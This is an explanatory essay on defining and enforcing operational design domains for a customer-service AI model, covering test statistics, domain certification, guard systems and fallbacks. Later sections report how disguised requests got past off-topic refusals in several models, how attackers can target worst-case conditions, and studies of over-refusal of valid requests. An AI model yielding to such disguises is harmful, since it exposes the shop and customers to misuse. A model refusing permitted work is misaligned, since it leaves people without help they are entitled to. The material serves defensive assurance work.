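In driving, this comparison is often hard to make. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that attributes are often defined too ambiguously for anyone to check whether a dataset contains them. The paper's AI-based system, FODSE, makes the definitions more precise and then looks for the attributes in the data. On two common driving datasets, it classified variants of lane markings with up to 96.8% accuracy and types of road user with up to 97.8%. The shop can check most of its attributes more easily, because its server can count tokens and record which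 tools were available.

No row covers how customers phrase their requests, so the shop describes that in an account of how staff wrote the test conversations.

### A condition that depends on another

In the context length row, the limit depends on the language. The shop's software can check this as one condition: the input is at most 32,000 tokens long, or the language is English or German. A 50,000-token conversation in Polish is therefore outside the domain, even though the domain includes Polish conversations and conversations of that length.

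A conversation can also cross this boundary as it grows. If a Polish customer's conversation has reached 31,000 tokens, attaching a manual may take it outside the domain in the middle of a repair enquiry, much as drizzle took the car on the motorway outside its domain. The shop also has to specify which language counts when a customer asks in English about a Polish manual.

### Counting the combinations

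Suppose the shop divides context length into four bands: up to 2,000 tokens, up to 8,000, up to 32,000 and up to 100,000. Ten languages, four input types, five tool sets, four length bands and three system prompts make

10 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 combinations.

The dependency rules out the longest band in eight languages. This removes 8 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 480 combinations and leaves 1,920. Model version and safeguards have one permitted value each, so they don't increase the total, but permitting a second model snapshot would double it.

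Instead of testing every combination of values, software engineers often use *pairwise testing*, in which every pair of values appears in at least one test. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), this works because most software failures depend on only one or a few conditions. Their example is a router that fails only when a particular protocol is used and traffic exceeds a certain rate. In a NASA application, 67% of failures were each triggered by a single value, and tests of all pairs would have caught 93%.

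The shop needs at least 50 tests to cover every pair, because there are 50 pairs of a language and a tool set, and each test can include only one of them. Without the dependency, 50 carefully chosen tests are enough. With it, the minimum rises to 51, even though there are fewer combinations. In a set of 50, each language gets five tests. English and German each need three of theirs for the shorter length bands, which leaves four tests between them for the longest band, but that band has to appear with all five tool sets.

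Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and they consider it insufficient for critical software. Some failures occur only when three or more conditions coincide, and the maximum number of conditions needed in the systems they reviewed was between four and six. The shop would need at least 200 tests to cover every combination of three values.

The shop can also measure the coverage of the test conversations it already has. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe measures that work for any set of tests, even one not designed to cover combinations. The shop's tests contain no Greek and no voice messages, so they cover at most 211 of the 247 permitted pairs in its domain, or 85%.

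These methods come from conventional software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time. A language model may handle the same request safely nine times and fail on the tenth, so testing a pair once gives little evidence of how often the model fails on it.

### What a test without failures establishes

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

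(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shop's 3,000 conversations without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. A pairwise set of 51 tests without a failure gives a bound of just under 6%.

To establish a bound of 0.001 in every combination, the shop would need about 3,000 trials per combination, which is 7.2 million for all 2,400 or 5.76 million for the 1,920 it permits. Even then, a combination with a failure rate just above the limit would have almost a 5% chance of passing, so some of the 2,400 bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the shop could divide the 5% risk of error among the combinations, but it would then need about 10,800 trials for each, or 26 million in total.

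Requiring no failures is also hard on good systems. An assistant that fails in 1 in 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.0016. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a sample size that limits both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one:

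*n* ≥ [*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p* is the rate the tester expects, *p*₀ is the limit, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the two risks. For an expected rate of 0.0005, a limit of 0.001 and risks of 5% each, both *z* values are 1.645, and the formula gives about 31,500 trials.

All these calculations hold only if the trials are independent and graders catch every failure. If staff wrote 300 conversations and had software reword each one ten times, the results could provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. If graders notice only 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.00125.

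### What the average hides

Three thousand trials in total are far too few to examine each combination, since they amount to 1.25 per combination if the shop spreads them evenly. When they follow the mix of last year's enquiries, they limit only the average over that mix:

*R* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *w* is a combination's share of conversations and each *p* is its failure rate. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are in Czech, include a photograph and use the refund tool, and that half of these fail. If no other conversations fail, the overall failure rate is 0.0005, so the shop's claim is true. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three such conversations and would have a 22% chance of containing no failures. But a customer who writes in Czech and sends a photograph to get a refund would have a 50% chance of receiving a harmful answer.

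Wiesbrock describes a similar problem with a system that has to detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Suppose it misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If each group makes up half the population, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the system roughly meets the requirement despite missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often. He proposes testing each group against the limit separately.

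Readers can do a rough version of this with the evidence column, by applying 3/*n* to each row:

| Part of the domain | Trials without a failure | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| With a photograph | 180 | 1.7% |
| With the refund tool | 150 | 2% |
| Above 32,000 tokens | 60 | 5% |
| In Greek | 0 | None |

The groups overlap, and each bound is still an average over its group, but these bounds are much more informative than "below 0.1%" for the whole domain. The shop can't run 7.2 million trials, but it could run another 3,000 with the refund tool, where a mistake costs money. The overall bound also holds only while customers keep to last year's mix.

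### The effect of use outside the domain

The shop's claim concerns conversations inside the domain, while its customers experience the overall failure rate, which also includes conversations outside it. If *q* is the share of use outside the domain, that rate is

*R* = (1 − *q*)*r*ᵢₙ + *q* × *r*ₒᵤₜ

With 5% of use outside the domain, a failure rate of 0.02 there and a rate of 0.001 inside,

*R* = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

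The overall failure rate is almost twice the rate inside the domain. The 5% of conversations outside the domain account for just over half of all failures. Even if the assistant never failed inside the domain, the overall rate would still be 0.001.

Halving either the failure rate inside the domain or the share of use outside it would reduce the overall rate to 0.001475. Reducing use outside the domain might be much easier, for example if many customers leave the domain by attaching a whole manual when one page would do.

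The 0.02 is an assumption, and the shop will often have no better figure because it didn't test conditions outside the domain. If the rate there were 0.1, the overall rate would be almost 0.006. The shop also can't estimate the 5% unless it can detect when a conversation has left the domain.

### Deriving the boundary from records

The shop's staff chose the permitted values by hand. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive a domain from records of conditions that the system has met. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as altitude or speed. Their method has six steps:

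1. Collect records that are known to be inside the domain and, if available, others known to be outside it. Set some of the inside records aside.
2. Merge records that are too close together for the measuring equipment to distinguish.
3. Give each remaining record a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wider curves than isolated ones.
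4. Combine the scores into one number between 0 and 1 for any new condition.
5. Narrow the curves until every record known to be outside scores below a chosen limit.
6. Use the inside records from step 1 to set a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future inside conditions, such as 10%.

If α₁ to α*ₙ* are the scores that a new condition *x* gets from *N* records, the combined score is

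α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

Two records that each give a score of 0.6 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition with several records nearby therefore scores higher than one with a single record at the same distance.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. For a domain made of two separate discs, the method's region overlapped with the true one by 86%. The hull, which also included the empty space between the discs, overlapped with it by 49%.

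They then applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system, using 622,110 records for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the validation points that the method placed inside the domain were actually inside it. But with a threshold set to exclude 10% of future records, the method identified only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The records did not cover large parts of either domain. The method therefore tends to treat areas without data as outside the domain, and for a new product those areas could be almost all of it.

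A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method finds conditions where data is dense, and these aren't necessarily safe. If customers often ask the shop's assistant how to run a washing machine with the door lock disabled, that request would fall inside the domain. Step 5 helps if staff mark such requests as outside. In the aircraft test, adding known outside points from an excluded region reduced wrong acceptances there from 4.2% to 0.55%. But the guarantee applies only to the marked points, so a dangerous request that nobody thought of could still be inside the domain.

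To use the method on text, the shop would first have to turn each message into coordinates. Another AI model could convert it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts are close together. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. With thresholds set as in step 6, it accepted at most 7% of outside points in tests that included the same five-dimensional domain. But the artificial tests went up to twelve dimensions, and nobody has shown that these thresholds would still work with the hundreds that embeddings often have.

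An embedding model would also undermine one of the method's advantages. Christensen and colleagues deliberately leave out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, because a learned detector would need its own safety assurance and ODD. An embedding model is a learned component too, so the shop would have to show that the model places dangerous and harmless requests far enough apart in all ten languages.

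Categories such as languages and tools are also a problem, because the method codes them as numbers and treats the difference between codes as a distance. If the shop numbered its languages alphabetically, Czech would be next to Dutch and far from Polish, a related language. The shop would do better to require an exact match on language, input type, tool set and system prompt, and derive only numerical limits such as context length from data. But this would divide the records among 600 groups, many of them nearly empty.

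The method therefore looks more useful to the shop as a check on its handwritten domain. If the records contain hundreds of Greek conversations and none above 60,000 tokens, the shop knows which gap in its evidence to close first.

### Adding probabilities to the domain

Wiesbrock, who works for a software company in Berlin, keeps a handwritten domain and adds an estimate of how often each part of it occurs. His starting point is that a single wrong answer doesn't show that an AI system is defective, so testers need statistics from a representative sample. His method has five steps:

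1. List everything that can occur in the domain, with its attributes, and divide each attribute into classes such as "light rain" and "heavy rain".
2. Record how often each class occurs overall, without regard to the other attributes.
3. Describe the dependencies, both strict ones, such as no snow in warm weather, and looser ones, such as higher temperatures around midday.
4. Have software calculate a probability for every combination that fits these frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.
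5. Draw test cases according to those probabilities and turn each into a concrete test. For example, "fast" might mean 50 to 150 km/h, and the software might pick 87.

The advantage is in steps 2 to 4. Engineers can look up how often it snows, but few could estimate the probability of snow on a high-speed line at dusk with two cars approaching a crossing. The software calculates this probability and updates it when somebody changes a class.

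Dependencies matter for the shop as well. In its tests, 6% of conversations include a photograph and 5% use the refund tool. If these were independent, 0.3% of conversations would have both, or nine in a sample of 3,000. But customers send photographs of damaged goods to get refunds. If half of the refund conversations include a photograph, the sample should contain 75.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a railway, modelling the weather, the track, signals, stations and crossing roads. The software generated random scenes from this model. In the AI-LOK research project, an early version produced test cases that engineers turned into simulations for an object detector. This shows the modelling is feasible, but his report gives no measured failure rate from those tests. He next plans an in-depth trial on an AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

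The best evidence that the probabilities matter is an earlier experiment in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) on a system that detects objects in photographs. Test sets designed to cover every pair of attribute values, or larger combinations, did not reproduce the detector's stated quality. Such sets are a poor basis for an average because they give rare combinations far too much weight. The shop therefore needs pairwise tests to look for unexpected interactions and a representative sample to estimate the assistant's failure rate.

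Testers can also reweight existing results. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Weighted by the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, both sets of results give 90.7%. Reweighting requires results for every class, so the shop could not use it to learn anything about the assistant's performance in Greek.

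A probability model would be easier to build for several of the shop's attributes than for a railway's, because server logs record how often customers use each language, input type and tool. The wording of requests is much harder to model. Software can pick a speed at random, but a person or another AI model has to write a complaint about a late delivery, so the result partly reflects that writer's habits.

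The method also requires testers to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources and recommends making the classes as fine as practical. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies fully to text, since a model may fail on a style of complaint that nobody recognised as a separate class.

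Past frequencies also don't predict deliberate attacks, so the shop would need a separate test in which people try to trick the assistant into paying undeserved refunds.

Neither of Wiesbrock's papers tests a system that generates text, and the 2024 paper leaves such systems for later work. The shop could still use a simple version of their method now. It could calculate the shares of languages, input types and tools in its logs, choose test conversations in the same proportions, and publish the shares and the results for each group with the declaration. Another company considering the same assistant could then substitute its own shares to estimate a failure rate for its customers, at least for the groups the shop tested.

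## Detecting and limiting use outside the declared conditions

The shop has to detect use outside its domain before it can measure or limit that use. A car uses its sensors to detect when it leaves its domain, and the United Nations rules then require it to reach a safe state. Detection matters because, as Heyn and colleagues note, nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside an ODD. A language model has no built-in way to detect an exit or respond to one. It will usually answer a Greek message or a request for a history essay just as it answers a question about dishwashers, so someone has to build a detector and choose a fallback.

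### Limits that software can enforce

How well a detector can work depends on the attribute. The shop's server can count tokens before the model receives them, reject a file type, or withhold a tool. If the refund tool isn't connected, the model can't pay a refund, however the customer phrases the request.

| Attribute | How software can check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Connect only the permitted ones | Configuration mistakes |
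| Context length | Count the tokens | Almost nothing |
| File type | Inspect the file | The type doesn't reveal what a photograph shows |
| System prompt, model version, safeguards | Compare them with the approved set-up | Configuration mistakes |
| Language | Run a language classifier | Short or mixed messages |
| Subject | Run a classifier or ask a second model | Borderline requests |
| Purpose | Infer it from the wording | Identical words can serve different purposes |

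Purpose is the hardest condition to detect. A customer who asks a shop how to open a washing machine's door by hand may want to rescue a trapped jumper or to run the machine with the door open. The shop can ask why, but it can't check the answer.

Even the easy checks need testing, since Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had an open internet connection that everyone thought was closed. These checks also work only on hosted models, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove them.

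### A guarantee for every prompt

The subject of a conversation can't be measured exactly, but *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a way to give a mathematical guarantee about it. The paper uses the example of a health service's chatbot that should never help with tax fraud, whatever the user types.

Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model responds to prompt *x* with exactly the answer *y*. The company running the chatbot defines a set *F* of forbidden answers. *F* can leave out harmless nonsense that nobody would want. The model is *domain-certified* at level ε if

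*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*

"Every prompt" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. Emde and colleagues know of no useful guarantee of this kind for a general model on its own, so they add a second, much smaller one. This *guide model*, *G*, learns only from text inside the domain. It receives the answer but never the user's prompt, and it calculates *G*(*y*), the probability of that answer as a piece of in-domain text. The combined system works in four steps:

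1. The general model writes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system calculates *L*(*y*|*x*) and *G*(*y*).
3. It accepts the answer if log₂[*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*, where *k* is a limit that the company chooses.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* attempts in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows from step 3. Rearranged, the acceptance rule is *L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*). The system can return *y* only when this is true, so the probability of returning it on any one attempt is at most 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*). Over *T* attempts, the probability *M*(*y*|*x*) that the whole system returns *y* is therefore bounded by

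*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* × 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for all prompts.

Suppose the general model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the answer is medical and 0.01 if it is about tax fraud. The ratio per token is then 2 for the medical answer and 10 for the tax-fraud answer. With *k* = 2, the limit is 2² = 4 per token, so the system accepts the medical answer and rejects the tax-fraud answer. For a 20-token tax-fraud answer, the bound with one attempt is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. A prompt that makes the general model more likely to write the tax-fraud answer also raises the ratio, so it can't make the system exceed the bound.

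### What the guarantee costs

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set *k* so that the system refused 10% of valid answers, 95% of the out-of-domain samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three domains.

The medical test shows most clearly how certification reduces the system's usefulness. The general model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide model was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden answers came from a general-knowledge dataset with its medical categories removed. Certifying the system at 10⁻⁵ against those answers meant refusing 15% of valid answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the system's score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false refusals at many settings, while loosening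 the bound only fivefold.

The system did much worse on medical questions from another benchmark, MMLU. It scored 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% at ε = 1, a setting that guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The guide model had learned from PubMedQA and gave many MMLU answers a low probability. Its real domain was closer to "text like PubMedQA" than to "medicine". Ryan and McDermid warned about this kind of gap between human categories and learned ones.

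When a tight certificate isn't needed, the same comparison of probabilities works well for detecting out-of-domain samples. At its best setting on the medical data, it rejected 99% of them and only 1% of valid samples. A company that mainly wants to keep ordinary users on topic could use it this way and avoid most refusals of valid requests.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, not the probability that at least one of them appears. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests per second could use a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ if one out-of-domain response a year is acceptable. This works if *F* contains a single answer, but with 1,000 forbidden answers, the certificate alone would allow up to about 300 such responses a year. The same tax advice can also be worded in a huge number of ways, each with its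 own bound. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up these bounds or listing everything in *F* is impractical, so they certify the system against a finite sample.

The guide model also scores answers without the context of the question. A guide model for a tax chatbot would give "once a year" the same score whether the user asked how often to file a tax return or how often to shower. The researchers suggest training the general model to repeat the question's subject in its answer.

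The certificate does not guarantee that an accepted answer is true or harmless. A small guide model may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so it could accept both "take this with food" and "never take this with food". Emde and colleagues describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. At the shop, the guide model could accept dangerous repair advice or another customer's order details because they resemble ordinary answers about repairs and orders. The certificate could stop the assistant from writing history essays, but it would do little to prevent the harms listed in the shop's safety claim.

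It also needs a fairly narrow domain, because a guide model for a general-purpose assistant would have to be trained on text about almost every subject and would then rule out very little.

*Lumos* (2025), by contrast, can address harmful answers directly. In one of its specifications, the tester builds three-turn conversations from a set of related harmful questions, and a separate judge decides whether each response is safe. The resulting certificate covers conversations drawn from the specified set, whereas Emde and colleagues' bound covers every prompt. The shop could write its own set of questions about dangerous repairs, but the certificate wouldn't cover questions outside it.

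### Asking a model to check the conditions

Another option is to give a model the written description of the domain and ask whether current conditions comply with it. The best tests come from driving, where the model judges the conditions from photographs.

In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum turned the published domain of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, into 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road is an intersection. They counted an image as inside the domain only if it passed all 11. People had judged 739 of the same 1,500 images to be inside the domain and 761 outside.

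| Model | Images inside the domain that it passed | Images outside that it passed | Share of passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4V | 294 (40%) | 104 (14%) | 73.9% |
| Vicuna | 573 (78%) | 650 (85%) | 46.9% |
| Vicuna with the best of 100 prompts | 656 (89%) | 514 (68%) | 56.1% |

ChatGPT-4V often replied that it was unsure, so a car that needed its approval would not have driven in most permitted scenes. Vicuna, by contrast, approved nearly every image, and its approvals were correct slightly less often than if it had approved them all.

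Vicuna still answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly, and 94.2% with the best prompt. These figures are much higher than the results for whole images, but a domain requires all its conditions to hold, so errors accumulate across questions. If errors were independent, a checker with 94.2% accuracy on each question would get all 11 right for only about 52% of images. The shop should therefore measure how often its detector is right about whole conversations, not just about each attribute.

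Some of the difficulty came from the wording of the domain. People can disagree about what counts as a "sharp curve", and the researchers had to agree on rules before they could judge consistently. They also found an image of a hiking trail that violated none of the written conditions, though openpilot's developers clearly never meant the system to drive there.

Newer models do better but still not well enough. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 232 concepts, from types of road marking to weather, with ten images of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the main concept in 73% of images, GPT-4o in 72%, Llama 4 Maverick in 67% and Molmo-72B in 45%. In an earlier comparison, GPT-4o's score ranged from 22% to 73% depending on the wording and structure of the prompt. The images were mostly taken by day and showed each concept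 clearly, so real driving would probably be harder.

This test couldn't measure false alarms because each image had only one label, so the researchers also used Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes with fewer and more common types of object. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects there, but only 71% of its detections were correct. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.2% and 82%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a model to serve alone as a car's domain sensor. They also warn that a false alarm can trigger a needless fallback, which is dangerous in dense traffic. They do think such models are useful for checking routes or records in advance, when people can correct the mistakes. None of the four is a leading model any more, so current models may do better.

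For text, the closest evidence comes from *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025). It tested downloadable models with system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a specific job, to see whether they refused questions outside that job. Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99% of on-topic questions in English and refused 99% of plain off-topic ones. Llama-3.3 (70B) also accepted nearly all on-topic questions, but refused only 70% of the off-topic ones. With the right model, a system prompt can therefore keep ordinary users within a subject fairly well.

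### Separate guards for narrow conditions

A detector can judge the domain one part at a time. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the view that engineers can't yet justify strong confidence in AI components. They prefer to surround these components with *guards*, simpler systems that can override the AI and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

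One guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard for a harmless object. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose dividing the domain into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own guard. In traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might look further ahead with cameras and slow the car. A detector recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. The detector also needs strong assurance, but its task is much simpler than driving, and they think it might not need AI.

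The shop could define its micro-ODDs by boundaries that software can measure exactly. When the assistant calls the refund tool, a conventional program could check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that a refund is due and that the amount is at most €50. When the assistant books a repair, another program could check the address and the warranty. Each tool call identifies the micro-ODD, so the detector is very unlikely to be wrong.

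This works less well for answers in plain text. The shop would need a classifier to recognise when a conversation had turned to repairs, and no simple program can verify repair advice. The shop could limit the assistant to instructions that a technician has approved, but the assistant would then leave many questions unanswered.

### Users who choose the conditions

The comparison with driving has a serious weakness because AI systems can face hostile users. Such a user can try many requests and keep whichever one works, whereas nobody picks the weather to make a car perform badly. The user can attack both the domain's boundary and the detector that identifies requests outside it.

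The shop's overall failure rate reflects its customers' usual mix of conversations, but an attacker can use the worst combination every time. In the earlier example, that combination was Czech with a photograph and a refund, and its failure rate was 1,000 times the average.

Lei and colleagues measured how much more often models fail to refuse off-topic questions when the questions are deliberately disguised. Three of the larger models they tested failed to refuse an average of 12% of plain off-topic questions in English, but 83% of disguised ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 70.72%, but according to its results table that is the increase in percentage points.) Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of the plain questions, but only 29% of the disguised ones in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi. A company that had tested only plain questions would have badly overestimated how well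 these models refuse off-topic questions, though the questions were harmless and a model might be more careful with dangerous ones.

This objection is weakest against claims that don't depend on the user's cooperation. A €50 refund limit in the payment software holds however persuasive the customer is, provided the software works and the model can't change it. The shop would also need a limit on total refunds per customer. Emde and colleagues' bound holds for every prompt, but only for the forbidden answers it covers. A claim that a model can't do something also withstands the objection if the testers tried at least as hard as the attacker would. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice assistant doesn't need access to chemical weapons instructions, and designers can remove that hazard by making such requests impossible.

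A claim based on a representative sample holds only for the people the sample represents. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with ordinary customers" can still be true and useful, but it isn't evidence about fraudsters, so the shop needs a separate claim about them. A domain defined by purpose, such as "homework help only", is the weakest kind, because a hostile user can state a false purpose.

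Declarations are still useful despite this objection, because most customers aren't attackers and need to know whether the assistant works in Polish. But a developer shouldn't claim that a list of permitted uses protects anyone from deliberate misuse.

### Refusing, handing over and logging

Once the shop detects an exit, it can refuse, hand the conversation to a person, or merely record what happened.

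Refusing is quick and easy for an assistant, and usually safer than stopping a car, which can block traffic. But refusal can still cause harm. A customer who reports a smell of gas in Greek needs at least an emergency number. An assistant that stops after cancelling an order but before placing the replacement leaves the customer with nothing, so it should complete or undo the current task first. An assistant can also refuse too readily. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Mistral (24B) refused nearly all plain off-topic questions in Hindi, but also about half of the on-topic ones.

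Staff can handle requests that the assistant can't, but only if someone is available, understands the language and has time to read the conversation. False alarms can use up that time. Suppose 500 of 10,000 daily conversations are outside the domain, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Staff would receive 450 correct alerts and 475 false alarms. At five minutes each, that is 77 hours of work a day, more than half of it spent on false alarms.

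Logging costs little and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't protect the customer in the current conversation.

| Fallback | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Exact limits, such as tools and file types | Leaves urgent or legitimate requests unanswered |
| Hand over to a person | Uncertain cases involving money or injury | Needs enough trained staff at all hours |
| Log only | Low-stakes cases where mistakes are easy to reverse | Any harm has already happened |

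Logs also let the shop estimate *q*, the share of conversations outside its domain, even with an imperfect detector. Let *s* be the share of genuine exits that the detector flags, *f* the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake, and *a* the share that it flags overall. Then

*a* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*, which gives *q* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the example above, the detector flags 925 of 10,000 conversations, so *q* = (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 5%. To estimate *s* and *f*, staff have to check a random sample of conversations by hand, including ones the detector didn't flag. They have to repeat this regularly, because *s* falls when users start disguising their requests, and using the old value would make the estimate of *q* too low.
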